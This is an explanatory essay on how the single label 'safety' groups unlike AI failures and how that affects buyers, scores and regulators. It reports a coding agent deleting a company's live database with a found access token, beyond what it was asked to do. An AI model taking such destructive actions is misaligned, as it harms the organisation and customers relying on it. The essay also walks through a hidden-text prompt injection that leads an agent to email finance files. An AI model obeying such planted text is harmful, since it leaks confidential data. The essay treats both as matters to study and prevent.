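# How grouping unlike AI failures under one safety label affects procurement and regulation

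## Four kinds of AI failure and how they differ

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems, organisations that buy them and authorities that regulate them often use "safety" to mean several different things. A chatbot may state something false, write something hateful or show one customer's records to another. If it can operate other software, it may delete those records. Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way a system can go wrong, with its own cause and consequence. A safety label is any single word, score, grade or certificate that stands for several failure modes.

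Safety labels matter most in procurement and compliance. Procurement is how an organisation specifies, selects, contracts for and monitors what it buys. Compliance means following the rules that apply to the organisation and keeping evidence of doing so. In both, the people who decide whether a system is good enough usually did not build it, and many will never test it. They rely on what others have written, so they need to know whether "safe" on a form refers to false statements, insults, leaks or deleted databases.

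A factual error is a false statement presented as true; people call it a hallucination when the model made it up. Offensive content is output that is hateful, harassing, sexual or otherwise objectionable to the people it reaches. Data leakage is the disclosure of personal, confidential or proprietary information to someone not entitled to it. An unsafe action is a harmful step that an AI agent takes through its tools, such as deleting records or sending money. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools and software as well as producing text.

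AI systems can fail in more than these four ways. *AgentDoG* (2026), a scheme from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for diagnosing agent failures, lists eleven failure modes, including writing malicious code and wasting time and money. But these four differ enough to show how unlike the failures grouped under a single label can be.

### An incident of each kind

In a report of 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police, which covers the English city of Birmingham, told a local safety committee about a match between West Ham United and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, includes a witness's account that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Eight days before that report,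 the committee had already advised barring Maccabi's supporters from a game at Aston Villa. The false match was also one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed, so the ban cannot be blamed on it alone.

The offensive content came from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that Grok posted several antisemitic comments on the social network X in July 2025. xAI blamed a software update that had reactivated discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

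The evidence for data leakage comes from anonymous posts. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) analysed 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms. One poster described a junior colleague pasting more than 200 customer records, with phone numbers and purchase histories, into an online chatbot while debugging a database query. Another reported that an AI tool had displayed a different user's access keys and internal web addresses. Rowe and colleagues treat such posts as noisy traces of harm, not as established fact.

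In April 2026 an unsafe action by a coding agent took nine seconds to erase the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported an outage of more than 30 hours, during which rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records.

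### Causes, measurements, remedies and rules

The table compares the four kinds of failure. Its frequency entries are rough judgements, because public records include complaints and incidents but seldom successful uses.

| | Factual error | Offensive content | Data leakage | Unsafe action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual cause | The model generates plausible text with nothing behind it, or repeats a bad source | A user asks for it, or training, filters and instructions are too weak to stop it | Someone gives data to the wrong tool, or the barriers between users fail | An agent misjudges its task and has more access than the task needs |
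| Who is harmed | People who rely on the answer, and people it describes | Readers, and people it attacks or depicts | People and firms whose information escapes | The organisation running the agent, and its customers |
| How often it occurs | Often, in ordinary use | Seldom in routine office work; in bursts after a product changes | Unknown, since many leaks go unnoticed | Seldom per task, though reports rose in early 2026 |
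| Worst case | A wrong medical, legal or policing decision | Sexual images of real children | Permanent exposure of many people's records | Permanent loss of data or money, or physical injury |
| How testers measure it | Questions with known answers | Human or automated raters; attack success rate | Planted secrets; attempts to reach another user's data | Simulated tasks, with every step open to inspection |
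| What reduces it | Checking against sources | Filters, training, limits on features | Access limits, separation of users' sessions | Narrow permissions, human approval, a way to undo |
| Law or contract term that applies | Professional duties, negligence law, accuracy terms | Online safety law, specific bans, acceptable-use terms | Data protection law, confidentiality clauses | Negligence law, liability and recovery terms |

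Attack success rate is the share of adversarial test prompts that produce the forbidden behaviour. It is a fairly good measure for offensive content. West Midlands Police could not have used it to judge Copilot's reliability on football fixtures, because the Copilot search was not an attack.

The remedies hardly overlap either. A filter that screens text for slurs would have allowed the sentence about West Ham, which is false but polite and discloses no secret. It would also have allowed the command that deleted the PocketOS database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, the company that hosted the database, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine and used it to send an ordinary deletion request. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The deletion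 took effect at once, although anyone deleting the same data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. PocketOS's founder said that the agent had also wiped the backups, but according to Abdelwahab they only looked unavailable, and Railway recovered the data.

Railway has some interest in describing this as a settings problem. Still, Abdelwahab concedes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to such requests. The delay is a good remedy for mistaken deletions, but it would not help with an invented football match. West Midlands Police lacked checking, and Cooke found that some of the report's material had never passed through the force's own intelligence staff. The chief constable had told inspectors and members of parliament that the force had used no AI in preparing the report. Computing's *West Midlands police admit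 AI error* reported that he later acknowledged Copilot's part in it. The force then stopped using Copilot "until further notice" and promised training, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*.

These failures are also measured differently, for a similar reason. A tester can check a factual answer against a key, but offensiveness needs a rater, and raters disagree. An unsafe action may leave no sign in the final text. An agent can delete a folder partway through a task and finish with a polite summary, so a tester who reads only the last message will score the run as safe. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), an update of the Shanghai scheme, therefore uses complete records of what an agent did. Its basic benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) contains 1,000 such records with about nine turns each.

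The law is just as uneven, and offensive content has attracted the most specific rules, largely because of a second and much worse episode with Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked it to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Grok produced the images because users asked for them, so July's explanation of a faulty update did not apply, and July's repair would not have helped. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual or intimate content since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros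 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The false football match led instead to a disciplinary process. The police conduct watchdog for England and Wales is investigating the former chief constable and four others (IOPC, 2026). One of them, a staff member, allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. In Europe, a general statute, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers leaks of personal data, while trade secrets depend heavily on confidentiality clauses. No regulator appears in either Farrant's or Abdelwahab's account of the PocketOS deletion. The customer complained in public, and the supplier restored the data and changed its product. An organisation in that position would have to rely on any recovery terms in its contract.

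### Likelihood and severity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong figure in one answer out of 100, and each mistake costs £50 to put right. The expected loss is 50 pence per answer. If an agent destroys a database once in 100,000 tasks, at a cost of £50,000, the expected loss per task is also 50 pence. A buyer who looked only at expected loss would treat the two as equal, but a firm can budget for a steady expense like correcting wrong figures, while the sudden loss of a database might close a small business. Likelihood and severity are therefore worth recording separately, even if someone later multiplies them.

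Rowe and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts, which runs from January 2025 to June 2026, is probably the largest public set of complaints about AI harm. About 16% of the posts concerned hallucinations and other inaccuracies. About 74,000, or 13%, concerned privacy, though many of these came from people who feared a leak but had not suffered one. Posts about agents' security and privacy failures rose sharply in early 2026, when agents that could operate a user's computer came into wide use. These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often each kind of failure occurs. People post about what annoys or frightens them, and Reddit's users are younger, more male and more American than the public. An automated filter selected the posts, and in a check of 100, about three in ten of those it had marked as describing AI harm did not.

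Tallies of incidents have the same weakness. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. A buyer cannot turn that count into a probability without knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period. A figure from a bad week misleads by overstating the risk from other products at other times, such as an office assistant in an ordinary month. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over the last days of 2025 and New Year's Day.

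A further group of harms, severe but rare risks, cannot be measured by counting. These harms seldom or never occur in ordinary use but would be very large if they did. The usual examples are AI that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, AI that carries out or enables a major cyberattack, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. These risks differ from the four failure modes first in scale. The PocketOS database was restored within days, but a released pathogen cannot be recalled, and it may harm thousands of people or far more, nearly all of whom never bought or used the system.

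Dangerous capabilities need a different kind of test from factual errors. To estimate factual errors, an evaluator can sample a few thousand answers and count the false ones. A sample of ordinary conversations shows very little about whether a system could help someone build a weapon, because almost nobody asks it to. Evaluators instead set tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, such as breaking into a simulated network, and test whether the system can do them and whether its safeguards would hold against a determined person. The results describe what the system can do under test conditions, but evaluators can only guess how often anyone will use that ability. Complaints can't replace these tests, because Rowe and colleagues found too few posts about weapons development, among 575,000, to give the subject its own category.

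### How one failure leads to another

Different kinds of failure can occur together. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a document from a supplier. The document contains a line of white text on a white page, invisible to the employee, with an instruction to find the files in the finance folder and email them to an outside address. The agent receives this line with the rest of the document. Language models do not reliably distinguish text they should read from instructions they should follow, so if the agent has access to both the folder and an email account, it may send the files and then return a good summary.

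This incident is an attack, an unsafe action and a leak. *AgentDoG* classifies such cases by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. Here the source is hidden text in a document, which specialists call indirect prompt injection, the failure is an action that nobody approved, and the harm is a loss of confidentiality. Lists that offer "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as alternatives force a choice between two descriptions of the same event, so two organisations with identical incidents may report different totals for each category. Separating failures from harms is also difficult, and *AgentDoG* itself treats unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a kind of agent behaviour about a page later.

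The distinction helps a buyer find where to intervene. Software could strip the hidden text before the agent receives it, an administrator could deny the agent access to the finance folder, or a person could have to approve each email that leaves the company. Any one of these might prevent the leak, and different people are responsible for each. If one of the Reddit accounts is accurate, an attacker has already gained access to a user's computer in a similar way, when a coding agent ran a command the attacker had planted in an error message during an installation.

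### Why buyers and regulators want a short label

Grouping these failures under a single label may be partly a mistake, but it has practical uses. A hospital or city council may have a dozen products to compare and nobody on its staff who can read the technical reports. Somebody must still decide whether to buy, and later defend that decision to an auditor. A common label makes the products comparable and gives suppliers one target instead of a new questionnaire from every customer. It also lets a board or a minister set a minimum standard without first learning technical terms such as prompt injection.

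Researchers also have reasons to use one label. *AgentDoG* keeps "safety" as the broad term because some incidents, like the one with the hidden text, fall under both sides of the usual split between "security" for attacks and "safety" for accidents. *AgentDoG 1.5* adds that nobody could compare results across different kinds of agent if each kind had its own categories and test. Both schemes allow an overall verdict of safe or unsafe, provided that the diagnosis behind it is kept.

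Regulators have a stronger reason to use a broad safety label, because narrow rules leave gaps. The British regulator Ofcom opened an inquiry on 12 January 2026 into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, and the case was still open in mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the inquiry could not cover Grok when used apart from X, because illegal images made that way fall outside the act. A general duty to keep a service "safe" would at least have given the regulator a basis for starting to look at that use.

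The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes something like that general duty. It requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, but does not list every risk. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced under the Act and found that none mentioned Grok. Under the heading "protection of minors", the reports dealt mostly with checking users' ages, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

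## How unlike failures came to share the name "safety"

Engineers, website moderators and researchers who feared human extinction all used the word "safety" before companies sold chatbots. Each group was trying to prevent a different kind of harm and had its own way of checking whether it had succeeded, but the meanings have since merged.

### Three older meanings

The engineers' meaning is the oldest. Safety science developed around machines that can kill people, such as aircraft, trains and power stations. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the field's usual definition, which is that a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable risk of harm. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment, and what counts as acceptable varies with the industry and the use. Standards such as ISO 26262 for cars rely on this definition, and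 manufacturers often use compliance with them as evidence that they have met their legal duties. Grok's antisemitic posts and the football match that West Midlands Police reported would fall outside the definition. The deletion of PocketOS's database might fall within it if a database counts as property.

Content moderators use "safety" in a different sense. From about 2000, online marketplaces, and later social networks, used the name "trust and safety" for the teams that handled fraud, harassment, hate speech and sexual images. Users cause most of this harm, and the usual remedy is to remove a post or close an account. When companies began to filter chatbot output, the moderators' categories were already available. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. They sorted the material under six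 headings adapted from the Trust and Safety Professional Association, a moderators' body: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They chose this scheme because most of the datasets fitted it.

The third group worried that AI systems might become more capable than people and pursue their own goals. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) says that a small circle concerned with largely theoretical catastrophes used the term "AI safety" among themselves for most of the preceding decade. People who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in other fields.

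Even within that circle, the word's meaning was widening. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the field's technical agenda, dealt with accidents, or "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025). Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Researchers could work on that problem without having any opinion about extinction, which probably helped make the subject respectable.

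By late 2023 governments were using "safety" to cover a wide range of AI risks. The discussion paper for Britain's international AI Safety Summit that year divided them into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Fearnley and Habli note that the societal harms included bias and disruption to labour markets. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

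Researchers have not settled on a meaning since. Onuoha and colleagues found at least three in the literature they reviewed. "Safety" could mean that a model avoids hateful or sexual content, that it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to make it produce what its developers trained it to refuse), or that an agent with tools will not commit fraud or leak private data. One international exercise tested agents in Kiswahili (Swahili) for fraud and leaks. Onuoha and colleagues thought it was serious work, but it covered none of their six categories. A reader, such as a purchasing officer, who concluded from it that "Kiswahili safety" had been evaluated would be wrong about hate speech, harassment and jailbreaks.

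### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli explain this spread with an idea from psychology. In 2016 Nick Haslam proposed that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time, which he called concept creep. In the 1970s psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour (Haslam's "horizontal creep"), such as shunning a colleague at work, and milder behaviour (his "vertical creep"), such as a single unintended slight.

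Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded both horizontally and vertically. The horizontal expansion added systemic injustices, such as biased hiring software, and existential risks, meaning human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. The vertical expansion added effects on mood and emotional wellbeing that are much less severe than injury, which helps explain why "safety" tests contain so many insults. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want benchmarks to cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content in order to protect users' mental health.

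Some of the evidence for those milder harms is weaker than it looks. Fearnley and Habli report that the mental state of more than 34% of participants in *EmoAgent*, a study by Qiu and colleagues, deteriorated after conversations with character-based chatbots, but those participants were computer simulations of vulnerable people.

"Creep" may also misdescribe part of this history. The people who worried about superintelligence took an ordinary English word for their own purposes, as the moderators had, rather than starting with ISO standards and loosening them. Fearnley and Habli partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that their account also covers the move from safety in general to AI safety in particular. They also do not count how writers used the word from year to year. Their quotations, most of them from 2023 onwards, show that the broad use exists but not when it grew.

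Extinction is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, since killing everyone would damage human health by any definition. Fearnley and Habli answer that writing on existential risk also concerns the loss of human autonomy and of people's capacity to create value, which is true of some of it. For a buyer or regulator, though, it matters more that nobody can count extinctions the way an engineer counts brake failures.

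Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they list two benefits. A wider idea of safety encourages people to look for more harms and to notice how they interact. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers writing a safety case now have more reason to state which harms they mean, whom they have protected and what they have traded away.

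Using "safety" this broadly causes confusion and disputes. Critics fear that the field will take on more than it can handle and that the word will lose any definite meaning. Researchers who dislike the movements associated with existential risk do not want the label, while others think that social questions don't belong under it. Merging safety, ethics and governance also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", a term Ren and colleagues use for presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

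The benefit to safety cases is more hoped for than shown. A supplier has to name a use and the harms it considered when it writes a safety case, but not when it prints "safe" on a web page. A broad legal duty doesn't ensure this either. X had to assess every serious risk on its platform, yet its annual reports left out Grok. The label alone is enough to produce the drawbacks, while most of the benefits that Fearnley and Habli list depend on somebody writing the harms down.

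### Trustworthiness as a second umbrella

American officials had meanwhile built a framework around another word. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published a voluntary guide to managing AI risk in January 2023. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), "trustworthy" is the broad term and "safe" is one of its parts. A trustworthy system has seven characteristics:

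- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST's definition of "safe", taken from an international standards document, is essentially the one engineers use. A safe system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. An organisation that used the NIST framework's vocabulary strictly would have separate words for a false answer, a leak and a physical danger.

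NIST also warns that the seven characteristics influence each other and that a system can do well on some and badly on others. It might be highly secure but unfair, accurate but impossible to interpret, or secure, private and transparent but inaccurate. NIST calls all of these undesirable and asks organisations to balance the tradeoffs. It gives the example of privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are sparse.

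However, NIST does not assign weights to the characteristics or set a minimum for any of them, and it makes everyone involved jointly responsible for deciding whether to use AI. That is sensible in a guide for every industry. But a supplier can claim to follow the framework without disclosing how it balanced the characteristics, and supplier and customer can each assume that the other did the balancing.

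In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks. Four concern content: dangerous, violent or hateful material; obscene, degrading or abusive material; confabulation, which is NIST's word for hallucination; and information integrity, which covers misinformation. Three concern data and ownership: data privacy, information security and intellectual property. The other five are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; harmful bias and homogenisation; environmental impacts; "human-AI configuration", which refers to people relying too much on a system or becoming attached to it; and "value chain and component integration", which refers to flaws in parts from other suppliers.

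This list is more useful to buyers than the seven characteristics because it names things that go wrong. But it is alphabetical, so weapons come just before hallucinations, and the profile links both to the characteristic "safe". The table applies the various definitions to the failures that concern buyers most. NIST itself did not sort the failures this way.

| | Engineers' definition of safety | NIST characteristic (2023) | NIST generative AI risk (2024) |
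| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | Only if injury or damage follows | Valid and reliable | Confabulation; information integrity |
| Offensive content | Mostly outside | Fair, with harmful bias managed, but only in part | Hateful content; obscene or abusive content |
| Data leakage | Mostly outside | Privacy-enhanced; secure and resilient | Data privacy; information security |
| Unsafe action | Inside, if it damages health, property or the environment | Safe | No entry of its own |
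| Severe but rare risk | Inside, though with little history to measure | Safe; secure and resilient | Weapons information; information security |

The twelve risks leave out unsafe actions because few organisations had agents with access to live databases in mid-2024. A buyer who treats the list as a complete checklist today would miss the failure that hit PocketOS.

NIST is revising the framework under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST's website still described the new version as in progress, and the seven characteristics remain in use. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced in April that NIST was preparing guidance for sectors such as energy, water and transport. NIST's *Draft Concept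 Note Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Trustworthy AI* bases that guidance on the characteristics as the framework defines them. The Action Plan's instruction does not mention reliability, privacy or weapons. If NIST also applied it to the generative AI profile, the entries on information integrity and environmental impacts would be the most likely to be affected.

European law also uses the word "trustworthy". In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, the Oxford scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt examined the AI Act before its adoption and argued that the EU was conflating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are, bans a few and sets requirements for those it calls high-risk. A system that meets the requirements presents a risk that legislators and standards bodies have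 judged acceptable, but Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that this doesn't mean citizens will or should trust it. Trust also depends on the institution that runs the system and on people's experience of it. After reviewing research on AI in the public sector, they concluded that the EU was promising more than regulation could deliver, and that people might trust systems more or less than the systems deserved.

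The charge is fair as a criticism of the word "trustworthy", but weaker as a criticism of the law, because safety engineers have always used "safe" to mean acceptable risk, and a legislature can require acceptable risk in a way that it cannot require trust. The Act also names health, safety and fundamental rights separately among the interests it protects. The practical danger is that a council officer who learns that a benefits system is "trustworthy under the AI Act" may take that as advice to rely on its answers, when it means only that the supplier has met the requirements for that class of product.

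### One name or several

By early 2024, people were arguing over how much the word "safety" should cover, and Albergotti interviewed several of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for well over a decade that AI could kill everyone, told him that preventing this and making sure that banks' AI systems "make fair loans" were different projects that needed different names. He said it is usually wiser "to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, said that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

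This advice is sound for a contract, because a buyer can test a promise about deepfakes and a lawyer can enforce it. It is harder to apply to a public body, which needs a single name and has to decide what its work covers. Albergotti compares AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm and doesn't have to fight discrimination or cut carbon emissions as well. That arrangement works because other agencies do those jobs. Discrimination law also applied to AI in 2024, but the agencies that enforced it probably had few people who could test a model. If an AI safety institute had taken a narrower name and left bias to those agencies, models might have been tested less for bias.

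Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gave Albergotti the opposite history. In her account, academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams first worked out what safe algorithms required, and always understood safety broadly. She said the British government's institute, announced in 2023, then tried to narrow the term to technical questions about future systems. American policy, she said, included young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, which had some support in both parties.

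Nelson and Albergotti are partly describing different groups of researchers. "Safety" had a broad meaning among moderators, and "AI safety" had a narrow one in the small circle that worried about catastrophe, so neither side can win the argument by showing that it used the word first. Yudkowsky and Mike Solana, a venture capitalist and frequent critic of content moderation, also attributed motives to their opponents, though neither offered evidence in the article. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on bias were broadening every term like "AI safety" to end efforts to prevent extinction. Solana said that the confusion benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff".

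The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most careful case for a broad definition. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, regardless of how people use the term now. On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They observe that many researchers would accept this if asked, but in practice often treat privacy or bias as marginal. Taking the definition seriously, they argue, would bring out the continuity between subjects that researchers have kept apart. It would also mean judging each effort to reduce harm on its merits, without automatically giving priority to catastrophes. They want specialists in social harms and specialists in catastrophic harms to work together more, and politicians to hear from both.

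Under the proposal, copyright disputes, job losses and the electricity use of data centres would all count as safety problems. Much ordinary product development would count as safety work, since a company that makes its model more accurate can say that it aims to reduce harm from errors, and this makes safetywashing possible. Judging every effort on its merits also requires a way to compare a small chance of a pandemic with a large number of unfair loans, which a common name doesn't provide.

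Still, Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, and a broad field does no harm by itself. Medicine covers both broken legs and cancer, but a pharmacist needs to know what each drug treats. Similarly, a buyer could accept all of their argument and reject "safe" as a product description.

### The renaming of the institutes

Some of Albergotti's sources worried more about the politics of the argument than about the philosophy. In March 2024 a committee that advised the White House on AI discussed what "safety" should cover. One attendee told Albergotti that a broad definition grouped bioweapons with content moderation, which is inherently political in a way that bioweapons are not. If the public came to think of AI safety as "woke AI", support for work to prevent bioweapons might collapse along with support for the rest.

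In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fearnley and Habli record that the original institute had listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination among its concerns. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the same week by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, said the institute would still cover harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new remit explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change.

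The Commerce Department followed in June, renaming the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept the voluntary agreements with AI developers and the testing for dangerous capabilities, for which the department named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also took on assessing foreign AI systems and resisting what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation. In 2024 Albergotti had described a mandate that ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, but the department mentioned neither of the last two when it announced the new centre.

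Both governments removed or passed over the contested social questions but kept the severe risks from weapons and cyberattacks, which they now called security. Nelson's remark about bipartisan support also holds up fairly well, because fraud stayed on the British list and none of her three examples was among the subjects the White House told NIST to remove.

Critics also thought the new name left out accidental failures. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that "security" usually implies an attacker, though Chinese has one word for both safety and security. An institute concerned only with attackers would neglect systems that malfunction, perhaps while running an electricity grid. The group compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but ignoring the aeroplane's condition. It was willing to see the American institute adopt the new name, provided the institute kept studying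 technical faults as well as misuse.

The criticism came within days of the British announcement, and later events answer part of it. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, which concerns how to make AI systems act as people intend even when nobody is attacking them. Loss of control therefore remained on its agenda. Ordinary malfunctions are harder to place in the announced remit. The false answer at West Midlands Police and the mistaken deletion at PocketOS involved no attacker, so they were the kinds of failure least likely to interest a body that defined its work by perpetrators. They are also among the failures most likely to trouble a buyer.

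It is less certain why the two governments did this. American hostility to one meaning of "safety" is on record. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Five months later President Trump signed the order on "unbiased AI" in federal purchasing, whose title referred to preventing "woke AI". Yet when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new centre, he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", which suggests that the new label, "security", also had some unwelcome associations.

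The British renaming came three days after Vance's speech. The British government may have wanted to please Washington, but the timing doesn't prove it. The Center for AI Policy offered two other explanations: governments increasingly saw AI as a form of national power, and some people had come to associate safety with emotional harm, a partisan subject. The first could account for the new names on its own.

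### "Not a safe AI company"

Even so, people kept using the word "safety". On 18 November 2026, a day before shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development that February, and said it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

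More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the organisers' own newsletter. They included Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on the social effects of algorithms. They probably did not all mean the same thing by "safe". A vaguer word can attract a larger coalition, which helps a campaign. Aguirre also signed, although in 2024 he had asked people to name their concerns precisely. In fairness to him, the statement does name self-improving AI before it uses the word "safe".

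Every charge in the statement is about how the company behaves. A hospital comparing chatbots could accept or reject all the charges and still not know how often Anthropic's model, Claude, invents a dosage or reveals a patient's record.

Anthropic's defence, quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), also concerned conduct, although Nolan did not present it as a reply to the statement. A spokesperson said the company had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a business could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. This treats safety as something suppliers compete on. A procurement officer would like to treat it the same way, but the spokesperson did not mention a measure for comparing suppliers.

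Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policy has from the beginning focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The signatories, by contrast, think Anthropic is recklessly helping to create the danger of a future catastrophe. Halting work on self-improving AI could satisfy them, but it would not change how many mistakes Claude makes.

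## How a single safety score is built and what it conceals

A procurement officer comparing suppliers on safety can find several published scores. Most are composite scores, single numbers calculated from several measurements. Anyone who builds one has to choose which failures to count and how to test for each, then put the results on a common scale, weight them and combine them. Each step involves a judgement, and a different but equally reasonable judgement can change which product ranks first.

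The usual way to combine results is a weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The composite score S is the weighted average of the results x on each measure, with weights w that add up to 1. If a chatbot scores 0.9 for resisting abuse and 0.5 for accuracy, its composite score is 0.7 with equal weights, but 0.58 for a buyer who puts four-fifths of the weight on accuracy.

### The judgements behind the number

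The choice of which failures to include matters most, because no later step can restore one that the builder left out. On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index meant to help people choose models. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, such as those about weapons or cyberattacks, while still answering harmless ones. The index omits bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. Those are fair reasons to begin with harms that almost everyone condemns. But a hospital could not use the score to judge how well a model protects patient records, and a model granting a harmful request did not cause the failures at PocketOS or West Midlands Police.

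The next choice is which tests to use. In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues reviewed 600 papers and identified eight aspects of trustworthiness, while acknowledging that the field had no agreed list. They used more than 30 datasets to build a benchmark for six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and robustness (how well a model copes with noisy or unfamiliar input). The privacy tests check whether a model recognises privacy norms and whether it discloses personal information from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. Some models showed awareness of the norms, while others leaked information. A single privacy score therefore combines two different things even before anyone averages it with a fairness score.

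Results also have to share a scale. A higher share of correct answers is better, but a higher attack success rate is worse, so one of them has to be reversed. Deciding whether equal gaps mean the same thing is harder, because a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 may be trivial on one test and a large improvement on another.

Equal weighting is itself a judgment that a loss of 0.1 on privacy matters as much as a loss of 0.1 on fairness. Its effect also depends on how the builder divides the subject into categories. If a list has separate entries for hate speech and harassment but only one for leaks, offensive content counts twice as much as leaks. Artificial Analysis deliberately gave refusals more weight than helpful answers because the harms in question are so serious.

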